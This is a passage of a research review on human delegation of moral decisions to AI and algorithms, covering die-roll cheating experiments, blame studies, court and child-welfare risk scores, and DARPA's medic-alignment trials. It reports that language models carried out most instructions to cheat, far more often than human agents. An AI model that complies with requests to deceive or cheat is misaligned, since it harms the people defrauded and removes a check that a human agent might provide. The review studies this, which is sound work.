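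Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial participants were more likely than selfish ones to involve the AI. This fits their explanation that the AI eases a guilty conscience, since someone who feels no guilt has no reason to spend time on it. But the finding doesn't rule out that some participants chose the AI because they already meant to be stingy, since a normally generous person could have wanted to keep more on this occasion.

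Random assignment avoids this problem. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which had more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (2025). In the first, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers assigned them either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. In the second, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were very similar.

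| Who reported | What the participant had to specify | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | the number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | which of three sets of past reports to learn from | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | a point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

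Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how explicitly people had to ask for the lie. Writing the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" spells out the lie, while people who turn a dial towards profit never have to state it and can tell themselves that the program worked out the rest.

The scoring probably exaggerates the drop in honesty. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. Participants choosing at random would therefore have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate the researchers found. Some people may have chosen the middle as a sensible compromise without thinking of it as lying. But people do seem to notice what a setting implies about them. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Köbis describes follow-up work in which people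 misused a setting less when it was labelled "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize profit", while explaining how the system worked made no difference.

When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, it seemed to matter much less whether a human or a machine received them. Of 390 people who wrote instructions for both a human and an AI, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for more from the AI than from the human. In a similar experiment with a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants told human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and AI agents 82.9 per cent. Being able to give vague instructions therefore seems to tempt people to cheat far more than having a machine carry them out.

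Human agents fully carried out only 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though the researchers paid them to comply. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the models' rates may be out of date. Even so, replacing a human subordinate with a machine may remove someone who would have refused such an instruction.

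None of these experiments fully meets both conditions for moral buffering either. Köbis and colleagues found worse behaviour, but participants' answers to many questions about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. Hüholt and Szech found less felt responsibility, but in a task where neither option was wrong. Tontrup and Sprigman come closest. Allocators who saw the AI as more responsible were also more likely to use it, but those allocators were self-selected.

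*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation can also improve behaviour, in a game where group members risk losing their money unless they jointly contribute enough. The later die-roll results don't contradict this, because lying about a die roll always earns the participant money, whereas someone who tells an agent to contribute nothing to the group may lose their own money as a result.

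### How outsiders assign blame

An operator might follow an AI's advice in the hope that others will blame the AI if things go wrong. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real money to test how well this works. Decision-makers either kept 100 points, worth £4, or kept 60 and gave 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had first read advice from an AI or a human. A separate sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

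| What the selfish decision-maker had been advised | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4 |
| To be selfish | 4.3 |
| To be generous | 6.1 |

Bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, which saved the decision-maker about 13 pence. It made no difference whether the advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a human (4.35). People considered decision-makers who followed the AI slightly more responsible than those who followed a human, by about two points out of 100, but didn't punish them more.

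Decision-makers who ignored good advice received more punishment than those who had no advice. Even generous decision-makers received slightly more punishment if they had gone against selfish advice. An operator who expects to be judged this way has a reason to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong.

Blame also depends on who decided how to cause the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. In five experiments, the first with 50 people and the others with about 160 each, British and American participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party was to blame.

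| Scenario | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI tells the human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |

A person who states only a goal finds it easier to ask for wrongdoing, and the first two rows show that they also receive much less blame for it, an advantage Köbis and colleagues did not measure. The last row is closer to the position of an operator who carries out a machine's recommendation, and there the human took most of the blame. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had neglected safety testing, participants blamed the user less but hardly changed their view of the AI. An operator may therefore fare better if an inquiry exposes the manufacturer's failures than if it only establishes that the AI was wrong.

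*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a 100-point slider, and gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human. They did this even when they imagined being that human themselves. In the experiment that tested why, the belief that an AI has less freedom to act explained a little under half of the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies.

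### Why the results on responsibility differ

An older study, *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), seems to contradict this. It asked 746 people about a driver with an AI warning system. When the system gave a warning and the driver crashed anyway, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible, on a 200-point scale, than when the system was switched off. They still held the driver far more responsible than the AI. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the two about equally responsible, so the AI received more credit than blame.

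The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared drivers who had an AI's help with drivers who had none, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. People may share responsibility with any partner, but share less with an AI than with a human. This would also explain why the Belgian cadets, who had either an AI's help or none, felt less responsible with the AI.

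Longin and colleagues also concluded that only an AI has this effect, because an ordinary warning device made no significant difference in a second study of 194 people. Their figures make this doubtful, since the driver's rating still fell by 17 points with the ordinary device. In samples of this size, the difference between that and the 28-point fall with the AI could easily be chance.

Hüholt and Szech's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Nyilasy and colleagues. In Hüholt and Szech's study, people who delegated to an AI felt less responsible than those who delegated to a human. In Nyilasy and colleagues' study, people who imagined working beside an AI felt more responsible than those who imagined a human colleague. The results may differ entirely because giving a decision away is different from sharing a task. Each study also has a weakness that the other avoids. The Karlsruhe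 participants made a real decision but chose for themselves whether to delegate, while the bank participants were randomly assigned but only imagined the situation.

### From small sums to decisions about lives

The stakes in most of these experiments were tiny. The most anyone could gain by cheating in the die game was 25 cents, and the participants were students and members of online panels, not people who approve strikes or jail defendants. An officer who lies risks their career, and usually gains nothing by approving a bad strike. The percentages who cheated or delegated are therefore very weak evidence of how often professionals would do so.

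The effect of vague instructions could still occur in high-stakes decisions, because it depends on people not having to spell out the wrong, which can be tempting even when no money is involved. A commander who would never write "accept ten civilian deaths for each fighter" might set a targeting system to prioritize speed and leave the software to determine how many civilian deaths to accept. People's reluctance to state taboo trade-offs also suggests this could happen. The effect would apply mainly to those who configure a system, since an operator who approves one strike at a time sees each target.

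People are likely to want to hand over hard choices at higher stakes too. In the Karlsruhe study, people had no money to gain by delegating, and they delegated to the AI more often when the consequences were real and when they found the choice difficult. Both conditions hold for decisions about lives. Remote operators, like these participants, may also never learn the outcome. But professionals have training and a duty to decide, and many may want to keep control. Even in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74 per cent of people who had tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves said they would rather do it themselves next time.

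The drone experiment applies to some military decisions better than others. Its participants could not save the drone by rejecting the AI's only option. An air-defence crew facing an approaching missile is in much the same position, because doing nothing may be fatal. But if an AI advises an operator to strike a house, the operator can refuse, and the people inside will live. That operator might therefore feel fully responsible even when the screen has only an "approve" button, unless superiors treat every refusal as a failure.

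Ordinary people are a suitable sample for the studies of blame, since the public and, in some countries, jurors judge operators after a disaster. Participants put most of the blame on the person who carried out an AI's instruction. They were judging crimes committed for money, but the finding may well hold for a fatal strike too. A military court would also consider orders, training and the rules of engagement, which none of the scenarios included.

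## Records of judges and child-protection workers using risk scores

Some American judges and child-protection workers have used risk scores for years to help decide whether to jail defendants or investigate families. The scores come from much simpler software than current AI models, mostly formulas that weigh a person's history in official records. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on courts and concluded that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But a small average effect can result from larger effects in opposite directions, and it doesn't show whether the judges who ignored a score were right.

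### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial and 150 of those released commit a crime. The records then contain 150 mistaken releases and 550 correct ones, but don't show what the other 300 people would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision selects which outcomes anyone sees. It makes overrides of risk scores especially hard to evaluate, since the records can reveal a mistake when a judge overrides a score to release someone, but not when a judge overrides it to detain someone.

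Random assignment solves part of the problem, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show. Suppose a court gives the judge a score in a random half of cases. Both halves should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released, so if the judge releases more of them in one half, the judge must have held fewer of them there. The same reasoning applies to people who would not offend. Let F be the share of all defendants whom the judge releases and who then offend, and R the share whom the judge releases and who don't. With 1 for the half with scores and 0 for the half without,

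difference in error rates = (F₁ − F₀) − (R₁ − R₀).

Court records contain all four quantities. The formula shows whether the score makes the judge wrong more or less often, but not how often the judge is wrong.

### A bail court in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first trial to test a risk score on a judge's real decisions. The trial began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. Court staff calculated the score for everyone at a first hearing, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The printout used age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases people on a written promise to return. The judge always had a police officer's sworn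 account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the judge chose a signature bond 75 per cent of the time without the printout and 74 per cent of the time with it. But the printout does seem to have made a difference when the counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues are split by what the software recommended.

| Software's recommendation | Judge required cash bail, no printout | Judge required cash bail, with printout |
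|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

The judge became harsher when the software recommended cash bail and more lenient when it didn't, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. The judge's agreement with the software rose from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent of cases, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

The printout did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. When the counts for new crimes from Imai and colleagues are put into the formula, F falls from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent with the printout and R rises from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent, so the error rate is about 1.7 points lower. The margin of error is about 7 points either way. The fuller analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. A trial of this size could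 still have missed a modest benefit.

The software alone would have required cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the judge without the printout, and much of the excess would have fallen on people who would not have offended. How bad that is depends on how one weighs needless bail against releasing someone who then offends or misses a court date. For violent crime, the data support preferring the judge to the software if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Someone who thinks a violent crime ten times worse than needless bail would therefore find no support for the judge in these results. A large language model tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judge, but much better models have appeared since 2024.

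One judge made all the decisions, and that judge may be unusual. The judge might also have applied lessons from the printouts to the cases without them, which would make the score's effect look smaller. Both papers describe their data as preliminary.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for felony sentencing statewide in 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) used this change to study how the score affected sentences. They examined tens of thousands of convictions from 2000 to 2004, according to The Washington Informer. Because the score was not randomly assigned, they had to separate its effect from that of anything else that changed in those years.

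In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, although judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. In the published version, they likewise report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. One reason is that judges systematically departed from the recommendations in ways "suggestive of alternative objectives". In particular, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending.

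A 19-year-old and a 45-year-old with similar records commit the same burglary. The 19-year-old is more likely to offend again, so a judge who wants only to prevent crime should give the younger burglar the longer sentence. Another judge may think that a 19-year-old is less able to resist impulses and pressure from friends, deserves less blame, and should therefore serve less time. The two judges can agree on every fact, including the risk score, but disagree about whether to base the sentence on its consequences (outcome-based reasoning) or on what the offender deserves (duty-based reasoning).

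The lenient judge accepts the software's risk estimate but requires a higher risk before imprisoning a young defendant, because imprisoning someone who is less to blame is a greater wrong. More accurate software would not, and should not, change that judge's mind.

There are good objections to judges' leniency toward young defendants. A burglar's youth doesn't lessen the harm to the people the burglar robs after being released, and those people aren't in the courtroom to say so. One could also argue that a legislature should decide how much youth counts, once and in public, so that a defendant's sentence doesn't depend on which judge hears the case. A judge can reply that some 19-year-olds are much more mature than others, and a general rule wouldn't account for this.

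Sentencing records can't prove that judges were lenient with young people because of a value judgement, since a judge who underestimated how often young people reoffend would pass the same sentences. But seeing a high risk score should reduce that error, so if the judge is still lenient after seeing the score, that is some evidence of a value judgement.

The leniency was only partial. The Washington Informer reports that after Virginia adopted the score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 12 per cent longer than those of older defendants. The score was factual advice, but it seems to have weakened the case for leniency towards young defendants without anyone arguing against it. A judge who sees only the total score can't easily tell how much of it comes from the defendant's age, and so may count youth against a defendant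 while believing it counts in their favour.

### Race and self-protection in Kentucky

Kentucky was among the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, as part of a 2011 reform meant to reduce imprisonment, according to The Intercept (2020). According to calculations in a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the associated recommendations.

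The economist Alex Albright studied who benefited from the reform in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). The gap between Black and white defendants widened after the reform. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises the two reasons: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode ratings of low and moderate risk more often when the defendant was Black. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the resulting decisions were more unequal than either the judges' earlier decisions or the recommendations alone.

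A judge can justify leniency toward a young defendant in open court, but could not defend treating a low-risk defendant more harshly for being Black. Some of these overrides may have had legitimate grounds, such as details of the charge that the score left out. Differences between counties could also have widened the racial gap, even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, because white defendants were more likely to appear before a judge who followed lenient advice.

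In later work, Albright asks why recommendations influence judges. Kentucky has used formulas to assess defendants' risk since 1976, as the Minneapolis Fed explains, so judges already had the predictions when the recommendations arrived. If recommendations work only by informing judges, these should have changed nothing. If they also protect judges, because a judge suffers less for a mistake that official advice supported, judges should have set lenient bail more often for the lower-risk defendants the recommendations covered. Albright tests this by comparing cases that received a lenient recommendation with cases that did not. The four-point rise in releases fits the theory that recommendations also protect judges, though other parts of the 2011 reform might have caused it.

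A judge can want protection from blame without feeling any less guilty, so this motive differs from moral buffering. It fits the finding by Leib and colleagues that people punish a decision-maker more for ignoring good advice. Judges quoted in Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a news article, described similar reasoning. They often deferred to the score on charges they attributed to poverty or addiction, where a mistake would do their reputations little harm. They were more sceptical of it when the charge was rape or domestic violence, partly because they thought the software handled such cases badly and partly because more was at stake for themselves and others.

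### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Child-protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflects the chance that a child will be reported again or removed from home within two years. If the score for removal risk reaches 18, the software marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

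For more than a year, a software fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong information. After the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues used it to test whether staff noticed when a score was wrong, since it would have been unethical to show staff wrong scores as an experiment. They recalculated the correct scores and compared cases that staff had seen as equally risky on the screen but whose correct scores differed. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the tool was in use for comparison.

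Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its introduction, but the rate rose from 58 to 71 per cent for cases whose correct score justified the mandatory mark. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory mark at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

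Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases the software marked as mandatory and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. Many of the wrongly marked families probably had scores just below the cut-off and may have needed a visit anyway, so these figures are not clear evidence of overreliance. Still, except in the highest band, staff hardly distinguished overestimated scores from correct ones. A worker who fears missing an abused child has more reason to question a low score than a high one.

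De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff caught so many errors. Staff could look up the original records, where the information was still correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also displayed the score without listing the facts behind it. Such a list might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff not to look further. The fault did not affect cases at random, so the study can't isolate its effect as well as a randomized trial could.

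### What the hotline workers were trying to do

Cheng and colleagues compared the county's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every case that scored 15 or more. The county later sent them corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the revised investigation rates.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
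|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Software alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap in staff's own decisions barely changed, so they "reduced" the disparity only by comparison with a policy that the county never adopted. The figures do show what could happen if an agency automated the decision to save money, as some critics fear. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared how decisions about Black and white children changed when the tool was introduced, and found that it reduced disparities. Both findings can be true, because staff with the tool can treat families more equally than either staff without it or the tool alone. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, which is a reason to want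 independent confirmation of the 2023 finding.

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out how they reached their decisions. The staff's main objection to the software was that it didn't take proper account of the current allegation. One caseworker said this was true even of a report that read "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". Nine of the 13 thought the score was too high for families with long official records and too low for families who could pay for private care. Because Black families in the county tend to have longer records, workers who corrected for this would narrow the racial gap even if they never thought about race. But five caseworkers said they did allow for racial bias in who gets reported.

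The researchers watched a caseworker review a family with a score of 20, the highest possible. The child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing, and the caseworker wanted to close the report. Another family scored 11, which its caseworker considered low. The mother was allegedly using drugs, one child had recently been truant, and some of the four children had serious dental problems. The caseworker recommended an investigation because of the combination, saying one or two of these problems would not have been enough. A third worker, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), dismissed a parent's prison term from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

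An operator could defend these reasons to the family. But the interviews took place three years after the decisions covered by the statistics, when staff were using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed staff the figures on racial disparities before asking about fairness. The explanations may therefore be more principled than the decisions were.

How staff overrides should be scored also depends on the staff's aims. The original paper counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, and a closed case as correct if neither happened. By that measure, the software alone was right 51.0 per cent of the time and staff 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, staff were right 50.4 per cent of the time and the software 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures show which is more accurate.

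The measure would be doubtful even with perfect data. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, which then counts as proof that the investigation was right. It can also help a family enough that nobody reports them again, which counts as proof that it was unnecessary. Staff also distinguished long-term risk from a child's immediate safety, and wanted to know whether a visit would help now rather than to predict removals two years away. Stapleton and colleagues compare grading them on the software's targets to judging a player at a game they are "not actually playing".

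### A trial that counted injuries

A fairer test would use an outcome that matters whatever staff were aiming for, such as whether children get hurt. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, and revised their analysis in February 2026. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The researchers linked the 4,681 children to statewide hospital records.

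Children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a result that chance would produce about 5 times in 100. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. They detected no change in how often children were reported again or removed from home. These results are promising evidence that the tool protected children, and the study needs repeating elsewhere.

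The teams achieved this without investigating more families than before, or more of the families with high scores, although they recorded looking at the score in at least 73 per cent of cases. They chose different families to investigate. Investigators, who normally didn't know the score, found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 per cent otherwise. The children whom teams that had seen the score decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer hospital visits related to harm later.

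Grimon and Mills think the teams were estimating something different from the score. The software predicts something close to the harm a child can expect if nobody visits, but the value of a visit is how much it would reduce that harm. If a visit would cut one child's expected harm from 10 to 9 and another's from 6 to 2, the second child should get the visit despite the lower score. The difference was important in this county, where the agency had already investigated, within the previous year, 30 per cent of the children with the top score.

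When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used words about time such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills infer that the score helped by summarising a family's history, so the team could focus more on what had changed. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

They also estimate how children would have fared if the software had decided alone, using assumptions that favour the software. The teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference could easily be chance. It is therefore plausible but not established that people and software together do better than software alone. Letting the software decide alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without the score.

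### Professionals and laboratory participants

In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the software about a fifth less often when given the printout, while Holbrook's students reversed more than half of the identifications that their robot disputed. The comparison is rough, because the court figure is a net change across different cases. But the judge could consult a police officer's account and the hotline staff had the family's records, whereas the students had only their memory of a symbol. Allegheny caseworkers also made their own recommendation before running the software, which is the order that helped hurried participants in the luggage-screening experiments.

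Experience seems to matter too, as it did for people identifying aircraft. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without it. This could be an early sign of moral deskilling, if newcomers never learn to judge a report for themselves. But the study compared different workers rather than following the same ones over time, and the senior workers were also far more likely to order investigations. If the difference does come from practice without the score, an agency will lose the people best able to notice a fault like Allegheny's as they retire.

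Overreliance and underreliance can occur in the same institution, and even in the same person. Allegheny's staff corrected many scores that were too low but often accepted ones that were too high. Kentucky's judges followed lenient advice for some defendants and rejected it for others with the same rating. An agency can't fix both problems by making overrides harder or easier in every case. A rule strict enough to stop one judge from demanding bail from a low-risk Black defendant would also stop another from showing mercy to a 19-year-old.

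## Trials and experiments with clinicians

Doctors and medics often face an ethical decision after making a diagnosis. A medic who knows how badly two soldiers are wounded still has to choose which one to treat first. An oncologist who expects a patient to die within six months still has to decide whether to say so, and whether more chemotherapy is worth its side effects. Researchers have tested AI in both situations, and have also tested how wrong AI advice affects diagnosis.

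### An AI that shares a medic's priorities

In the Moment is a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military technology. It concerns decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, such as whom to treat first on a battlefield. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes DARPA as wanting algorithms that go beyond decision support and can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities". The AI would choose the patient without anyone approving the choice, and the medic's only remaining ethical decision would be whether to delegate that choice to the AI.

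DARPA (2022) planned to score how closely an algorithm's decisions match a particular person's and to test whether that score predicts trust. DARPA (2023) hired different companies to measure people, build the algorithms and run the evaluation, so that no company evaluates its own algorithm.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues first used triage scenarios to score how each US military medic makes decisions on four attributes. Merit focus is how far a medic ranks patients by the patients' own moral responsibility for what happened, and affiliation focus is how far a medic favours patients from their own unit. The other two attributes are how much medics protect themselves when there is danger, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

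Engineers then build an AI that decides according to a chosen profile. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios in which each answer carries a label, such as high or low risk aversion. An AI set to high risk aversion passes if it picks the answer with that label. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured. A small language model with no profile chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. When the researchers prompted the same model to give weight to what patients deserve, it chose the other person first, citing their greater "moral merit". *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a page by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes a more elaborate version in which a language model scores each option against the attributes and a separate statistical formula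 turns the scores into a recommendation.

Finally, each medic sees the decisions of an AI with a profile close to their own, one with a profile far from it, and a baseline AI with no profile. The medic rates how much they trust each AI and chooses which they would rather delegate to.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the army's 25th Infantry Division, and analysed the answers of 64. Medics trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Yet when they had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible because some people rate every system high and others rate every system low, which obscures a difference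 in ratings but doesn't affect a choice between two systems.

The medics had to pick one of the two options even if they would rather have kept the decision themselves, so the 85 per cent is not the share of decisions they would hand over.

Smith and colleagues found a similar link in an earlier part of the programme, with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 87 per cent greater when the AI's triage decision matched the participant's own. They could not have judged whether the AI's decision was medically sound, so its agreement with their own was one of the few things they could base their trust on.

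### The British trial

In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trial with DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists the attributes as merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life a patient could expect. Participants worked through scenarios at a desk and then in virtual reality, so the researchers could establish each person's priorities. They then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic", actually an AI either aligned or misaligned with them, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. Dstl's March 2026 announcement does not give the number of participants or the results.

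The researchers waited until after the exercise to tell participants that the medic was an AI. This separates the effect of shared priorities from people's opinions of AI, which is useful for testing the theory. But it also means the trial measures willingness to delegate to a like-minded colleague, and medics who know they are dealing with a machine may be less willing.

### Sound or only comfortable

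There is a reasonable case for delegating to an AI that shares one's values. A single experienced medic can't reach 200 casualties, but Dstl hopes an AI applying that medic's principles could help others treat more people faster. If the medic will be held responsible for the decisions anyway, they have good reason to want the AI to decide as they would.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI should consider how accurate its beliefs are and what it can do that the person can't, as well as whether it shares their values. Trusting an AI with every kind of problem would require almost perfect alignment. For a particular kind of problem, it can be rational to delegate to an AI with noticeably different values if it is accurate enough.

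Suppose a medic must repeatedly choose between two casualties, and a wrong assessment of their injuries always leads to the wrong choice. One AI has exactly the medic's priorities but assesses the injuries correctly only 70 per cent of the time, so it makes the choice a fully informed medic would want in 70 per cent of cases. Another AI has different priorities in one case out of ten but assesses injuries correctly 90 per cent of the time. It makes the choice a fully informed medic would want in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. The last term covers cases where different priorities and a wrong assessment together lead to the right choice. The medic should prefer the second AI, unless the cases where its priorities differ are much more serious. A medic who judges an AI by how familiar its choices feel might well pick the first.

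Medics also have no right to act on some of the measured preferences. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers. A preference for one's own unit may do little harm when it breaks a tie between equally injured patients, but the aligned AI in the thief example passed over the patient with the worse injuries. A human medic with the same bias would affect only the patients within reach, while software could apply that medic's bias to everyone on the battlefield.

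*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found in simulations that fully aligning a robot with an extremely risk-averse human could reduce both performance and trust.

People sometimes choose an adviser that disagrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 British and American adults and showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often (40 per cent of the time) picked the adviser that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They could also choose no adviser, and did so 12 per cent of the time when the AI would only be consulted and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The stakes were much lower than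 in triage, but these refusals suggest that an experiment can hide much of people's reluctance to use AI if it makes them choose an adviser.

According to Kitware, the programme's second phase has moved from medicine to cybersecurity, and DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60 to 85 per cent. That target is poor on its own because delegating a decision to a bad AI would count as a success. In the published results, medics are more comfortable with an AI that decides as they do. To show that delegation is sound, the researchers would also need evidence that patients do at least as well when medics delegate, and that medics refuse to delegate to a like-minded AI that misjudges injuries.

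### Prompting doctors to talk about dying

Most cancer patients die without a recorded discussion of what they want from their remaining treatment. One reason is that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could get clinicians to start more of these conversations. The 2019 trial involved 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine clinics of the University of Pennsylvania Health System.

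Every Thursday, software estimated the chance that each patient with an appointment the following week would die within 180 days. Clinicians received a list of up to six patients with the highest risk, leaving out anyone below 10 per cent. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded them to consider having the conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient. A weekly email showed how their number of conversations compared with their colleagues'. All the clinics started without the system and adopted it in a random order, so the researchers could compare clinics that had it with clinics still waiting.

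*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the same clinics until April 2020, by which time the study included 20,506 patients.

| Visits with a recorded conversation | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, to November 2019 | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| High-risk patients, to November 2019 | 3.6% | 15.2% |
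| All patients, to April 2020 | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| High-risk patients, to April 2020 | 3.4% | 13.5% |
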